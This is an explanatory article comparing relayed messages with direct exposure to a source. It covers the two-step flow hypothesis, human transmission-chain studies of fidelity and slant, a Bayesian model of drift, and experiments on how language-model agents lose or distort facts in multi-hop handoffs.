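# Opinion change through intermediaries: how relayed messages compare with direct exposure to a source

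## What relayed influence is and how it is compared with direct exposure

Relayed influence is a change of opinion that a message causes in somebody who got it through a go-between. Suppose a resident of a town posts a long argument online for closing the high street to cars. Anna reads the post and texts a three-line summary to Ben, who never sees the original. By the evening, Ben is a little more in favour of the closure than he was that morning. This change may be relayed influence from the resident's post.

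The resident is the *source*, the person, outlet or AI system that a message or position comes from. Anna is the *intermediary*, who receives the message and passes on some version of it. Her own reading of the post is *direct exposure*. Ben receives a *relayed message*, which can be a word-for-word repeat, a paraphrase, a summary or even an endorsement alone ("I've read it and he's right"). A *hop* is one transfer from one participant to the next, so the argument reached Anna in one hop and Ben in two. Ben's *stance* is his position for or against a statement, measured on a numerical scale, such as 45 out of 100 on "the council should close the high street to cars".

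Anna and Ben could also be language models. Companies now build systems in which several language models read and build on one another's output. An *agent* is a language model that reads messages and acts or replies as one participant in such a system. The *handoff* is what one agent forwards to the next. It can contain much less than the agent read, perhaps only a verdict with a confidence figure or a sentence of reasons.

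### The 1940 election study

Social scientists encountered this problem during the American presidential election of 1940. Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed what became Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research, wanted to follow voters in Erie County, Ohio, while they made up their minds. In the archived data set *Erie County Study, 1940*, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (2006) describe four groups of about 600 voters each. The team reinterviewed three of the groups only once, but interviewed the fourth every month from May to November so that it could watch opinions change during the campaign.

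The staff noticed the influence of other people while working through the answers. *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow* (Herrero, 2025) reconstructs the moment from the Columbia archives. In 1943 Helen Schneider, a 23-year-old graduate student, wrote to Lazarsfeld that most of the voters who gave any reason for their decision admitted that someone had persuaded them to vote, which she thought looked "darned impressive". *The People's Choice*, the book that Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published in 1944, turned this into a hypothesis that ideas often pass from radio and newspapers to "opinion leaders", and from them to people who take less part in politics. They called this the two-step flow of communication. In 1987 Katz, Lazarsfeld's co-author on the follow-up study, called it the book's "brilliant afterthought". The word "afterthought" is fair, because the result had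 surprised the team and nobody had set out to trace a message from a broadcast through one person to another.

Some of the evidence rests on only a few people. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (2025), in *H επιλογή του πολίτη*, the authorised Greek translation of their book, compared what 483 panel members intended in October with what they did in November. Sixty-five of them, about 13 per cent, did not do what they had said they would. Six of the 65 had meant to stay at home but voted, all of them Republican, and all six said that a Republican campaign worker had called at the last moment and talked them into it.

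That is clearly personal influence, but it may not be *relayed* influence. A party worker on a doorstep may be repeating arguments from the radio, or may be getting a particular person to go out and vote, which no broadcast could do. The voters could name the caller, but we can't tell from the name where the caller's arguments came from. The change in these six people was also in whether they voted at all, which is not quite the same as a change in their opinion of the candidates.

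In 1944 the Bureau obtained money for a second study, this one of personal influence. Its interviewers questioned more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois. They were told to "Get the circle!", which meant learning enough about each woman to draw the network of people who influenced her. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results in 1955 as *Personal Influence*, with chapters on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Schneider worked on this project too. In a 1947 memorandum, one of those Herrero recovered, she wondered whether personal influence is the "initiating force" of a change or a "catalytic agent" that only hastens it. This is hard to learn from interviews, because a woman can say who talked to her about a film much more easily than she can say whether she would have seen it anyway.

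### The objection that news needs no intermediary

The main objection to the two-step flow is that people mostly get their news straight from the media, even if other people influence them afterwards. For *A Revision of the Two-step Flow of Communications Hypothesis*, van den Ban (1964) interviewed 303 farmers, nearly all those in three Dutch communities. The mass media were usually the most important source when they first learned of a new method, according to 75 per cent of them, while 75 per cent said personal contacts (other farmers, the local advisory officer or salesmen) mattered most when they decided whether to adopt it. Only 33 usually heard of new methods first from other farmers. That number should be much higher if a small group of leaders follows the media and everyone else listens to the leaders, as the theory claims. Both leaders and followers used the mass media and personal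 contacts, at different stages.

Van den Ban asked farmers what "usually" happened, because questions about particular methods would have told him little about those who adopt late. His percentages therefore reflect farmers' general impressions of themselves. The same pattern appears in research on other subjects, though with exceptions. According to one study he reviews, more than half the population heard about the shooting of President Kennedy from another person, then usually turned to the media to confirm it.

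Katz (1957), in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, judged the two-step hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". One refinement was that most opinion leaders were influenced mainly by other people, even though they used the media more than those they influenced, so two steps were too few to describe how influence spread.

Verling Troldahl, a communication researcher, tried to adapt the two-step model to account for the objection. *Tvåstegshypotesen modifierad*, a digest by Munck af Rosenschöld and Törnqvist (1967) for Sweden's psychological-defence board, sets out his reasoning. In his model, information travels in one step from the media to everybody, while influence takes two steps and occurs only when people meet content that clashes with what they already think. The clash is uncomfortable, so they ask an opinion leader for advice. The follower therefore starts the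 second step, whereas the original theory seemed to imply that the leader did. But people pick advisers from their own circle, and circles tend to think alike, so the advice will normally push followers back to their old view. They change their minds only if the adviser has already met the same content, consulted someone better informed and changed position as a result.

The argument predicts that an intermediary can cancel a message's effect as well as pass the message on. *A Field Test of a Modified "Two-Step Flow of Communication" Model* (Troldahl, 1966) tested the model with a field experiment in the Boston area. Troldahl described the results as "far from definitive", though he thought they called for a reappraisal of the hypothesis. Munck af Rosenschöld and Törnqvist considered the experiment less successful than the theory and left it out of their digest. So it remained unsettled whether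 people who hear unwelcome news and then ask for advice end up with different opinions from people who hear the same news and ask nobody.

### Content, opinion and cause

Much of the argument over the two-step flow failed to separate three questions: whether the content reached the receiver intact, whether the receiver's opinion changed, and whether it would have changed without the source. Van den Ban's farmers reported where they first heard of a method, which concerns how content reached them, and whose word counted in their decision, which concerns opinion. Neither answer establishes what a farmer would have done if the farming papers had never written about the method.

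Researchers who study how well content survives retelling measure *fidelity*, which is how much of the original is still correct and present after a given number of hops. Fidelity is not a reliable measure of influence, because a garbled message can still be persuasive, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

A relayed message's fidelity does not measure its influence on readers. Suppose the resident's post makes ten factual points and Anna's summary gets nine of them right, a fidelity of 90 per cent. A hundred people like Ben read the summary, and their average stance is 42 out of 100, the same as for a hundred similar people who read nothing on the subject. The summary did not shift the average, perhaps because the points were dull or already familiar. Now suppose Anna instead writes one line, "Even the shopkeepers want it closed", which keeps only one of the ten points. Fidelity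 falls to 10 per cent, but the people who read that line average 52, ten points above those who read nothing. Ranking the two messages by fidelity alone would put the less influential one first.

### Which groups to compare

To find out whether the opinion would have changed anyway, a researcher needs to compare people, or runs of an AI system, that differ only in the persuasive content. The *induced shift* is the difference in stance between a run with that content and a matched run without it. Suppose an experimenter randomly divides people like Ben into five groups and measures each group's average stance at the end (the numbers are again invented).

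| What the group received | Average stance, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No message | 42 |
| Anna's own thoughts on the closure, from before she saw the post | 47 |
| Anna's summary of the post | 50 |
| The post itself | 54 |
| The summary and the post | 55 |

Compared with no message, reading the resident's post moved people 12 points and hearing Anna's summary of it moved them 8. Some of those 8 points come from Anna's own opinions, which she would have shared anyway. People who heard from her before she had seen the post stood at 47, 5 points above those who received no message. The post therefore accounts for only 3 of the summary's 8 points. That is a quarter of its direct effect, rather than the two thirds that comparing 8 with 12 would suggest.

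Both fractions are correct. Two thirds measures how strongly Ben reacts to Anna's message, whatever went into it. The quarter is the relevant figure for a persuader deciding whether Anna is worth reaching. When a study compares a relayed message with silence, crediting the whole difference to the source confuses the influence of the person relaying the message with the influence of the message itself. It is easy to make the same mistake about the doorstep callers of 1940.

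The last row covers people who get both versions, which is common. The original post adds five points for people who already have the summary, while the summary adds only one for people who have read the post. With real participants, a one-point gap could easily be chance, so a study needs large groups before it can conclude that a second version adds nothing. Political scientists have since used roughly similar groups to compare partisan television with conversation about it, and researchers who build test environments for persuasion among AI agents compare paired runs in a similar way.

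Measuring one group before and after a message cannot replace the matched run, because opinions also change for other reasons. Campaigns continue, and people who have just answered a question about the high street may start thinking about it. Averages can also hide individual changes. In the Erie County panel, 42 per cent of those with a party preference in October intended to vote Democratic, and 41 per cent of those who voted in November did so. Because Lazarsfeld and colleagues had interviewed the same people twice, they could see that about one in eight had changed course in some way and that the changes had mostly cancelled out.

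Random assignment matters for a different reason. Without it, people choose their own intermediaries. The Dutch farmers tended to name as "good farmers" neighbours who had much more contact with the advisory service than they did, and to pick friends closer to their own level. A farmer who seeks out a well-informed neighbour may already have been leaning towards adopting the new method, in which case a survey would overstate the neighbour's influence.

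### How stance is measured in people and in AI agents

Studies of people usually measure opinion change by asking participants to rate their agreement with a statement, then comparing groups or repeating the question later. Asking people what changed their minds is a weaker method, since they can report only the influences they noticed. Lazarsfeld and colleagues knew this and used statistical comparisons to look for influences that voters were less aware of.

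Researchers commonly measure an AI agent's opinion in one of two ways. The first is to ask the agent for a rating from 0 to 100, as in a survey. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce 60 one time and 70 the next, and researchers have to ask it repeatedly to get a stable average.

The other way uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next word before it produces one. A researcher can offer five numbered answers, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and read the probability of each number. If these are 5, 15, 30, 40 and 10 per cent, the weighted average is 3.35. If they are 5, 10, 25, 45 and 15 per cent after the agent has read a persuasive message, the average is 3.55. The most likely answer is 4 both times, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would have seen no change.

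Neither reading necessarily reflects a lasting belief. A conversation does not ordinarily change the model's trained parameters, so a persuasive message affects the model only while it is in the text the model is processing. If the same question is asked in a new conversation, the earlier stance will normally return unless the system has stored notes from the first one. Changing the wording or order of the answers can also change the results, and an agent may state agreement because the conversation so far leans that way. People's answers have some of these weaknesses too, and a stance reported a minute after reading a post may be gone within a week.

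Even a brief change of opinion can be enough for relayed influence. An agent that leans towards the persuader's position for only one exchange may write its handoff during that exchange, and the next agent will read the handoff even if the first would no longer give the same answer.

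## How people change a message when they retell it

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the children's game of telephone. The first participant reads a text and tells a second about it, aloud or in writing. The second, who has not seen the text, tells a third, and so on. The researcher keeps every version and can find where in the chain a detail disappeared. Lazarsfeld's interviewers in Erie County could not do this because they met the voters after the conversations had taken place.

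Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, pioneered the method, which he called serial reproduction, in his book *Remembering* (1932). According to *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), his British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture.

Researchers now score each version by splitting it into units, or single pieces of information such as "17 Republicans are running". To measure the message's fidelity, they count the units that have been lost, added or changed since the previous version. Some researchers also count the sentences for and against a position, and ask participants for their opinions before and after the task.

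### How much of the content survives

For *Modeling political information transmission as a game of telephone* (2018), the political scientist Taylor Carlson passed election news through short chains of people. In July 2015 she showed 150 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, a *New York Times* article about who was running for president. She asked them each to write a message about the candidates to people they talked about politics with. Another 150 people each read one of these messages and wrote their own, and a final 150 did the same with the second group's messages. The participants who read messages knew nothing about the people who had written them.

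Almost all the lost information disappeared when the first group turned the article into messages. The article contained 1,659 words and 228 units of information, while the first group's messages averaged 53 words and contained about seven units, or 3 per cent. Later messages were slightly shorter, averaging 47 words in the second group and 43 in the third, and only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

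Carlson also counted distortions, and found about 65 per message in the first group, 9 in the second and 8 in the third. The scoring was strict. Writing "many Republicans" where the article had "17 Republicans" counted as a distortion, and so did adding anything new. Her two scorers disagreed about distortions more than she would have liked, so she averaged their counts. Plainly false statements were rare. In later work, she found at least one factual error in about 7 per cent of people's summaries of accurate articles.

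She measured only content, so the experiment doesn't show whether the third group thought any differently of the candidates. It also doesn't show whether people forgot details or chose to leave them out. She offered no reward for being thorough, and few people telling a friend about the election would list every candidate's campaign manager.

Moussaïd and colleagues used longer chains and face-to-face conversation. Participants discussed triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial. Only one of them had heard of it. In each of 15 sessions, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views. A second person then came in, and the two talked for as long as they liked. The first person left, a third came in to talk with the second, and so on for about ten people.

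In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three, all distorted, reached the last one. The participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest over the first two positions. After that, each remaining piece had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing each time the message was passed on.

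The chains also became less alike. At the first position, an average of 53 per cent of what people mentioned in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth this had risen to 87 per cent. People in one chain ended up talking about Greenpeace protests and people in another about breastfeeding, although both chains had started from the same six articles.

### What happens to the slant and to opinions

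Moussaïd and colleagues measured opinion as well as content, marking every sentence as negative, neutral or positive about triclosan. The message became more worrying as it got shorter, because positive sentences disappeared faster than negative ones. On the fitted curves, about 24 per cent of the negative sentences were left at the tenth position, compared with 11 per cent of the positive ones.

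Speakers seem to have edited the message towards their own view. Those who later rated triclosan as more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring sentences and keep or add alarming ones, while some less worried speakers did the opposite. The link was fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.25 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

The researchers conclude that a chain of retellings preserves opinions better than facts. Their evidence that a message's slant changed its hearers' opinions, a correlation of 0.55, is not strong.

 

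Part of that correlation comes from how it was calculated. It compares each person's change (last answer minus first answer) with the gap between message and person (the message's negativity minus the first answer). Both differences subtract the same first answer, so they tend to rise and fall together even if the message had no effect. Three columns of unrelated random numbers with the same spread, combined in this way, give a correlation of 0.5.

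People who have never heard of triclosan can't rate its dangers, so the researchers first asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general. Some of the apparent change of opinion may therefore come from the change of question.

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) provides better evidence and also measured both content and opinion. In the study, 154 people passed written messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Everyone rated the danger of their chain's topic before reading and again after writing their own message.

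Perceived danger rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, but this is not an induced shift because there was no matched group that read nothing. The differences between participants are more informative. Among people with the same first rating and the same knowledge of the subject, those who read a message that was 10 percentage points more negative raised their ratings by about 4.5 points more on average. This analysis accounts for the first rating separately, so it avoids the arithmetical problem in the triclosan study. Participants who said they knew more about the subject changed their ratings less.

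The negativity also carried over into what people wrote. Other things being equal, a message 10 points more negative led to a reply about 6 points more negative.

 

It is less clear that retelling makes every subject sound worse. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, while those about food additives did not. Jagiello and Hills attributed this to dread, the fear of catastrophes people cannot control. But when they compared the two subjects directly, they found no significant difference in how fast negativity grew, and with seven chains on each subject they could have detected only a large one. Research on retold news points towards a general tendency. Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim found that factual details declined while opinion and negativity grew, according to the American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game*.

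The form of a message may matter as much as its tone. A news report on unemployment benefit, for instance, can follow one claimant through a week or give the national figures. Political scientists call the first an episodic frame and the second a thematic frame. Aarøe and Petersen (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks*, argue that episodic frames better suit the way people naturally think, so people pass on more of their content and these frames influence opinion more after retelling. They tested this with a game of telephone played through successive online surveys of nationally representative samples. Each participant read the previous person's recollection, answered questions about their own opinions and then retold the story, so the researchers could measure both what people passed on and how it affected opinion.

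Aarøe and Petersen asked people to retell the story as accurately and literally as they could, with as many details as possible. Carlson asked only for a message about the candidates. Her instructions are closer to ordinary conversation, where people may never mention a statistic they could remember if pressed.

### Showing people the original again

Going back to the source is an obvious remedy for a message that has changed in retelling. Jagiello and Hills tried this by splitting each chain in two at the sixth person. On one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message. On the other, a different sixth person read both that message and the original articles. Both branches continued to an eighth person.

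Seeing the articles again made the messages more accurate. The distortion rate was 20 per cent for people who had the articles and 61 per cent for those who did not. People who had the articles also put many more new statements into their messages, as one would expect, since they had 1,500 more words to draw on.

The slant was harder to correct. In the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was more negative than the first person's, whether or not the sixth person had read the balanced articles. Jagiello and Hills suggest that the fifth person's negative message led readers to pick out the negative parts of the articles. If so, someone who reads the relayed version first may interpret the original differently from someone who starts with the original.

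The researchers' summary calls the remedy "ineffectual", which is too strong. Only seven people in the nuclear chains saw the articles again, and the researchers compared their messages with those of seven others. The two groups' messages did not differ significantly in negativity, but a comparison this small could easily miss a useful improvement. It also measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

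### Reading the article or hearing about it

None of these chain studies directly compares people who read the original with people who only heard about it. Carlson made that comparison in *Through the grapevine* (2019). She first measured the content of information as it passed from official reports to news outlets to other people. She then randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of Americans to read either a news article about the economy or a message somebody else had written about that article, and measured what they learned and what they thought.

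People who got the message from another person generally learned less than those who read the article. But in her summary for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Carlson reports that people learned as much as the article's readers if their informant knew more about politics than they did and belonged to the same party. Most of this advantage seems to have come from the informant's knowledge rather than the shared party.

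People who read the article tended to change their view of its subject, the economy, while people who read messages about it tended to change their view of side issues, such as whether President Trump was doing a good job. Those who got their message from a Republican thought better of Trump than those who got it from a Democrat or read the article itself.

A good informant can pass on an article's facts and still leave the listener with a different opinion than the article would have. A balanced article can become partisan in the retelling, and listeners may not notice because they know the friend who told them reads respectable newspapers. In research on partisan television, too, conversation has sometimes affected opinions as much as watching the programme.

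The experiment does not show how much of this opinion change came from the article. Every informant read the article before writing, but a Republican informant might have written something favorable about Trump without it. Carlson had no comparison group like the one in the high-street example, which heard Anna's own thoughts.

### A model of drift towards prior beliefs

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, two cognitive scientists, showed in 2007 that a chain of retellings can lose the source's position even when everyone in it reasons correctly. They were studying how languages change as each generation learns from the last, but the mathematics also applies to opinions.

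In Griffiths and Kalish's model, each learner uses the previous learner's message to work out which of several hypotheses is right. The learner starts with a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before any message arrives, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a *posterior*, the probability afterwards. The learner then chooses a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen, and produces a message based on that choice for the next person. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners share the same prior, the chance that a learner far down the chain holds a hypothesis ends up equal to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the source believed.

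Suppose the case for closing the high street passes along a row of neighbours. Position A is that the council should close the street, and position B is that it should stay open. The source is certain of A, while every neighbour starts with a prior of 0.3 for A. Each person gives the next an argument for the position they hold 80 per cent of the time and, through clumsiness or bad luck, an argument for the other position 20 per cent of the time.

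Ben, who is first in the row, hears an argument for A. His prior for A is 0.30, so out of 100 possible speakers, he expects 30 to hold A and 70 to hold B. Of the 30, 24 would argue for A. Of the 70, 14 would do so by mistake. So 24 of the 38 speakers arguing for A hold A, and Ben's posterior for A is 24/38, or 0.63. If he had heard an argument for B, it would have been 6/62, or 0.10.

Since the source holds A, Ben hears an argument for A with probability 0.8 and for B with probability 0.2. After this one hop, his chance of ending up at A is 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.52, only slightly better than even.

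If Ben holds A, the next neighbour, Carla, is in the same situation and has a 0.52 chance of holding A too. If he holds B, her chance of holding A is only 0.20. Weighting these by the probability of each case gives her an overall chance of 0.52 × 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.20, or 0.37. The table continues the calculation and adds a chain whose source is certain of B.

| Hops from the source | Chance of A if the source is certain of A | Chance of A if the source is certain of B |
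|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

By the fifth hop, nobody could tell from a neighbour's position which source had started the chain. The share of people holding A stops changing at 0.30. If 30 of the 100 imaginary speakers hold A, 38 listeners hear an argument for A, and 24 of them choose A. The other 62 hear an argument for B, and 6 of them choose A. That makes 30 again, so the share stays the same at every later hop.

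Clearer messages slow the drift but don't stop it. If messages were right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of A would still be about 0.73 after ten hops, but it would keep falling towards 0.30. Chains of language models also drift towards states that the models are biased towards, though possibly for different reasons.

The result depends on how people choose. If each neighbour takes the more probable position, instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, the chance of A no longer has to settle at the prior. With a prior of 0.3, an argument for A makes A more likely than B, so everybody believes what they hear and the chance of A settles at 0.50. With a prior of 0.1, B remains more likely after an argument for A, so Ben and everyone after him choose B. People probably do something between these two ways of choosing, so the prior still matters, but the end point need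 not equal it.

Griffiths and Kalish also assume that everyone starts with the same prior, but the participants in the triclosan experiment did not. Their first ratings averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so quite a few started on the unworried side. A chain of such people has no single prior to return to, and each person's final opinion depends a good deal on who that person is.

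Real speakers also edit what they pass on, which contradicts another assumption, that they make only honest mistakes that listeners know how to allow for. Moussaïd and colleagues modelled this editing. In their model, a listener moves part of the way from their own starting view towards the slant of the message, then adds or removes statements at random, but more often in favour of their new view. They estimated from the experiment that people move about 45 per cent of the way. In their simulations, the message often became almost entirely positive or entirely negative after many retellings, and carried opinions beyond where the group had begun. For example, on a scale where 1 is entirely negative, somebody who starts at 0.65 and receives an entirely negative message moves to 0.81. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could become positive or negative, because a few chance changes early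 on grew larger with each retelling.

Griffiths and Kalish predict that a long chain ends at the shared starting view, while Moussaïd and colleagues often predict that it ends at a more extreme one. Ten hops with a varied group of people are too few to decide between these predictions. Alarming statements may also simply be more memorable, whatever people believed beforehand. A chain made up only of people who think triclosan is safe would be a useful test. If the message became more reassuring along the chain, prior opinion would be the better explanation.

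In ordinary life, the assumption that fails most often is that each person hears a message only from the person before them. People also read the news themselves, and several friends may pass on the same story. Few of van den Ban's Dutch farmers, for example, would have been five steps from the source with no other information.

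## How language models change a message when they pass it on

Researchers can also play the telephone game with language models. Each agent receives a text with an instruction such as "rephrase this" and passes only its own version to the next agent. Researchers can run hundreds of chains from the same starting text, which would be impractical with people, so they can tell a regular pattern from one odd retelling. The outcome depends heavily on the instruction and on how capable the model is. A capable model keeps nearly all the facts when told to copy everything, but when told to pick out the important parts, it can lose most of them, along with the source's doubts and much of the emotion.

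### Early experiments on drift

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 agents, using six models of the time. The texts varied in toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. In some chains, each agent had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In others, the agents had to take inspiration from it or continue it.

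Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity changed little when agents rephrased the text, but changed more when they had more freedom. The effect on length depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

Perez and colleagues described this drift in terms of *attractors*, values towards which repeated retelling pulls a text. To find one, they fitted a straight line that uses a property's starting value to predict its value after 50 hops. Suppose (with invented numbers) that positivity runs from -1 to 1 and the line is 0.3 + 0.4 × the starting value. A gloomy text that starts at -0.5 reaches 0.1 after 50 hops. Applying the line again gives 0.34 after 100 hops and 0.44 after 150. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66, 0.56 and 0.53 at the same points. Both are approaching 0.5, the attractor's position, which is 0.3 divided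 by (1 - 0.4). The attractor's strength is 1 - 0.4, or 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no pull and 1 means that every text ends at the same value.

Any line with a slope between -1 and 1 has an attractor under this formula, so it isn't surprising that the researchers found one for every combination of model, instruction and property. The differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, and they were stronger for toxicity than for the other properties.

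This looks like the drift towards prior beliefs in Griffiths and Kalish's model, but Perez and colleagues tracked measurable properties of the text to avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do. They also found that results after one hop poorly predict results after many. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first hop, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic by the ninth.

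Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts survive repeated translation in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*; Perez and colleagues had not checked whether the facts survived in their study. Small models translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times, and a stronger model checked each version's facts against the original. In one original news item, a lorry driver paid a fine because slabs had fallen off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story had changed so that a bus received the fine, and the currency was dollars. After 100 rounds, a small car was getting $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and the story included an explosion.

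Translating through French or German did much less damage than translating through Thai. On news articles, one of the two main models lost facts about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French, and the other more than five times as fast. Mohamed and colleagues reduced the distortion by giving the models stricter instructions and making their word choice less random. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that text drifted less when agents only had to rephrase it.

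Both experiments used old, mostly small models, and few real systems would translate a document into Thai and back 100 times. The results show that errors can build up, but they are weak evidence of how much information a current model loses when a message is relayed a few times in an ordinary multi-agent system.

### Copying twelve facts over six hops

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how language models change a message as they pass it along short chains. A program generated briefs for handing over a piece of work, such as moving software to a new system. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, including who was responsible, the deadline, the budget and what was prohibited. The first agent read the brief and reissued it, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Every agent was told to pass on the complete handoff.

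Zeng compared five formats:

- ordinary prose;
- prose with an added instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly;
- JSON, a standard data format, here with six fixed headings;
- "triples", which are lines made up of a subject, a relation and an object;
- lines pairing a label with a value, such as "deadline_days: 14".

Zeng scored each message by having a strong model answer twelve questions using that message alone. A program then compared the answers with the facts behind the original brief. The facts were invented, so the model could not fill in missing ones from general knowledge. Zeng used the same model to answer the questions for every message, so a weak relay could not get a low score just because a weak model had read its messages.

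With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the strong model, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived six hops in every format, and all of them survived with the exact-prose instruction. When each agent first had to say which part of the handoff was most urgent and why, its messages became 24 to 53 per cent longer, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points.

The weak model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with 61 to 82 per cent of the facts, depending on the format. It lost some on *first encoding*, when it turned the original brief into the required format, and others *in transit*, when it copied a message already in that format.

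| Format (weak model) | Facts correct after hop 1 | Facts correct after hop 6 | Percentage points lost in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with instruction to be exact | 96% | 82% | 14.5 |
| JSON with fixed headings | 80% | 75% | 4.7 |
| Triples | 82% | 61% | 20.7 |
| Label and value | 77% | 62% | 14.2 |

Ordinary prose lost 21.8 points when relayed, the most of any format. JSON was hard for the weak model to write but easy to copy. In JSON, 94 per cent of the facts that were correct after the first hop were still correct after the sixth, compared with 74 to 85 per cent in the other formats. Fixed headings may help because they give each fact a place that the next agent also has to fill. However, Zeng tested only one format with fixed headings, and the model may instead have copied JSON well because it had seen a lot of it in training.

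The best format therefore depends on the length of the chain. Exact prose still preserved more facts than JSON after six hops. If each format kept losing facts at its current rate, JSON would overtake prose around the ninth or tenth hop, but Zeng did not test chains that long.

The same distinction applies to people. In Carlson's experiment, nearly all the loss occurred when the information was first encoded, while the triclosan chains also kept losing information as the message passed from person to person.

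Zeng compared only two main models, which differed in maker, in size and in how Zeng ran them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of the other differences. A partial repeat with a second strong model gave much the same pattern as the first strong model.

### What happens to a planted error

Zeng also tested whether later agents would correct a mistake. Chains run by the weak model were split in two after the third hop. In one branch, a program replaced the name of the person responsible with a plausible wrong one, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". The other branch kept the right name, so any difference between the two came from the error.

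The wrong name was still there three hops later in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived in 86 to 100 per cent of the matching branches, so the agents kept the false name about as often as the true one. The label-and-value format lost the error most often, but it was also poor at keeping true facts.

These percentages cover only the 164 of 200 chains in which the right name was still there for Zeng to replace. In the other 36, the weak model had already lost the name.

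The wrong name caused no detectable loss among the other eleven facts. Zeng could rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points for triples, but for ordinary prose the loss could have been as large as 13. A wrong name is also an easy case, because nothing else in the brief depended on who was responsible, so agents had no contradiction to notice. An agent might question a deadline that falls before the start date, but Zeng did not test such errors. The agents also did not argue with one another, unlike those in experiments that plant false passages in a debate.

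### When a handoff has to condense

Zeng's agents had to keep everything in the message, whereas many agents in practical use have to extract the main points, make a plan or give a verdict. Zeng cites an experiment by Ruicheng Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages of delegated work, and suggests that the loss came from stages that changed the content instead of copying it.

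In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much handoffs between model calls reduce accuracy. They gave mathematics problems to 21 models and divided the work into stages, each a separate call to the same model. In one version, each stage received only what the previous stage had written. In the other, each stage also received the original problem. The "decomposition tax" is the second version's accuracy minus the first's.

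The largest drop in accuracy from relying on handoffs in the main set of tests was 40.5 percentage points. It occurred with the model gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition-style problems. The model solved 55.5 per cent of them when all its stages could see the problem, but 15.0 per cent when the stages depended on the handoffs. It solved 79.5 per cent when it did everything in a single call.

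The loss was greatest where a stage had to condense the problem. It averaged 15.2 points in systems that told a stage to pass on only the quantities and the question, and 3.9 points in those that told it to restate the problem. An invented example helps to explain why. A theatre sells 240 tickets, three times as many cheap ones as expensive ones. How many cheap tickets does it sell? A stage that lists the quantities and the question may write "240; 3; number of cheap tickets". The numbers are correct, but the list leaves out how they are related, so the next stage can't determine whether to multiply, divide or do something else to reach the answer, 180.

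The condensed handoffs were also lists, while the fuller ones were in prose, so Bu and colleagues tested the effects of condensing and format separately. These are the results for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in points of accuracy lost.

| What the stage had to pass on | In prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and the relationships between quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

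Condensing and listing together cause a larger loss than the two separate effects added up. Adding a few words to the list instruction, asking for "every relationship stated between them", cut the loss from 36.5 to 7.0 points. The same words reduced the loss for all nine models the researchers tested this way on MATH-500.

A more capable model does not necessarily avoid the problem. The newer gemma-4-12B solved 86.5 per cent of the problems in one call, but its score fell by 37 points with handoffs. Zeng's strong model lost almost nothing because its task was to preserve the content. This suggests that capability does more to prevent copying errors than to prevent losses caused by an instruction to leave things out. However, the two experiments used different models and measured different things, so the comparison is rough.

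Giving a stage the problem again worked best after the handoff that had lost information. In one system with a single condensing handoff, gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose by 23.5 points when the stage after the handoff was given the problem, but fell by 2.5 points when only the stage before it was. The later stage was the better choice for all seven models, since giving the earlier stage the relationships in the problem again helps little if it then leaves them out of what it passes on.

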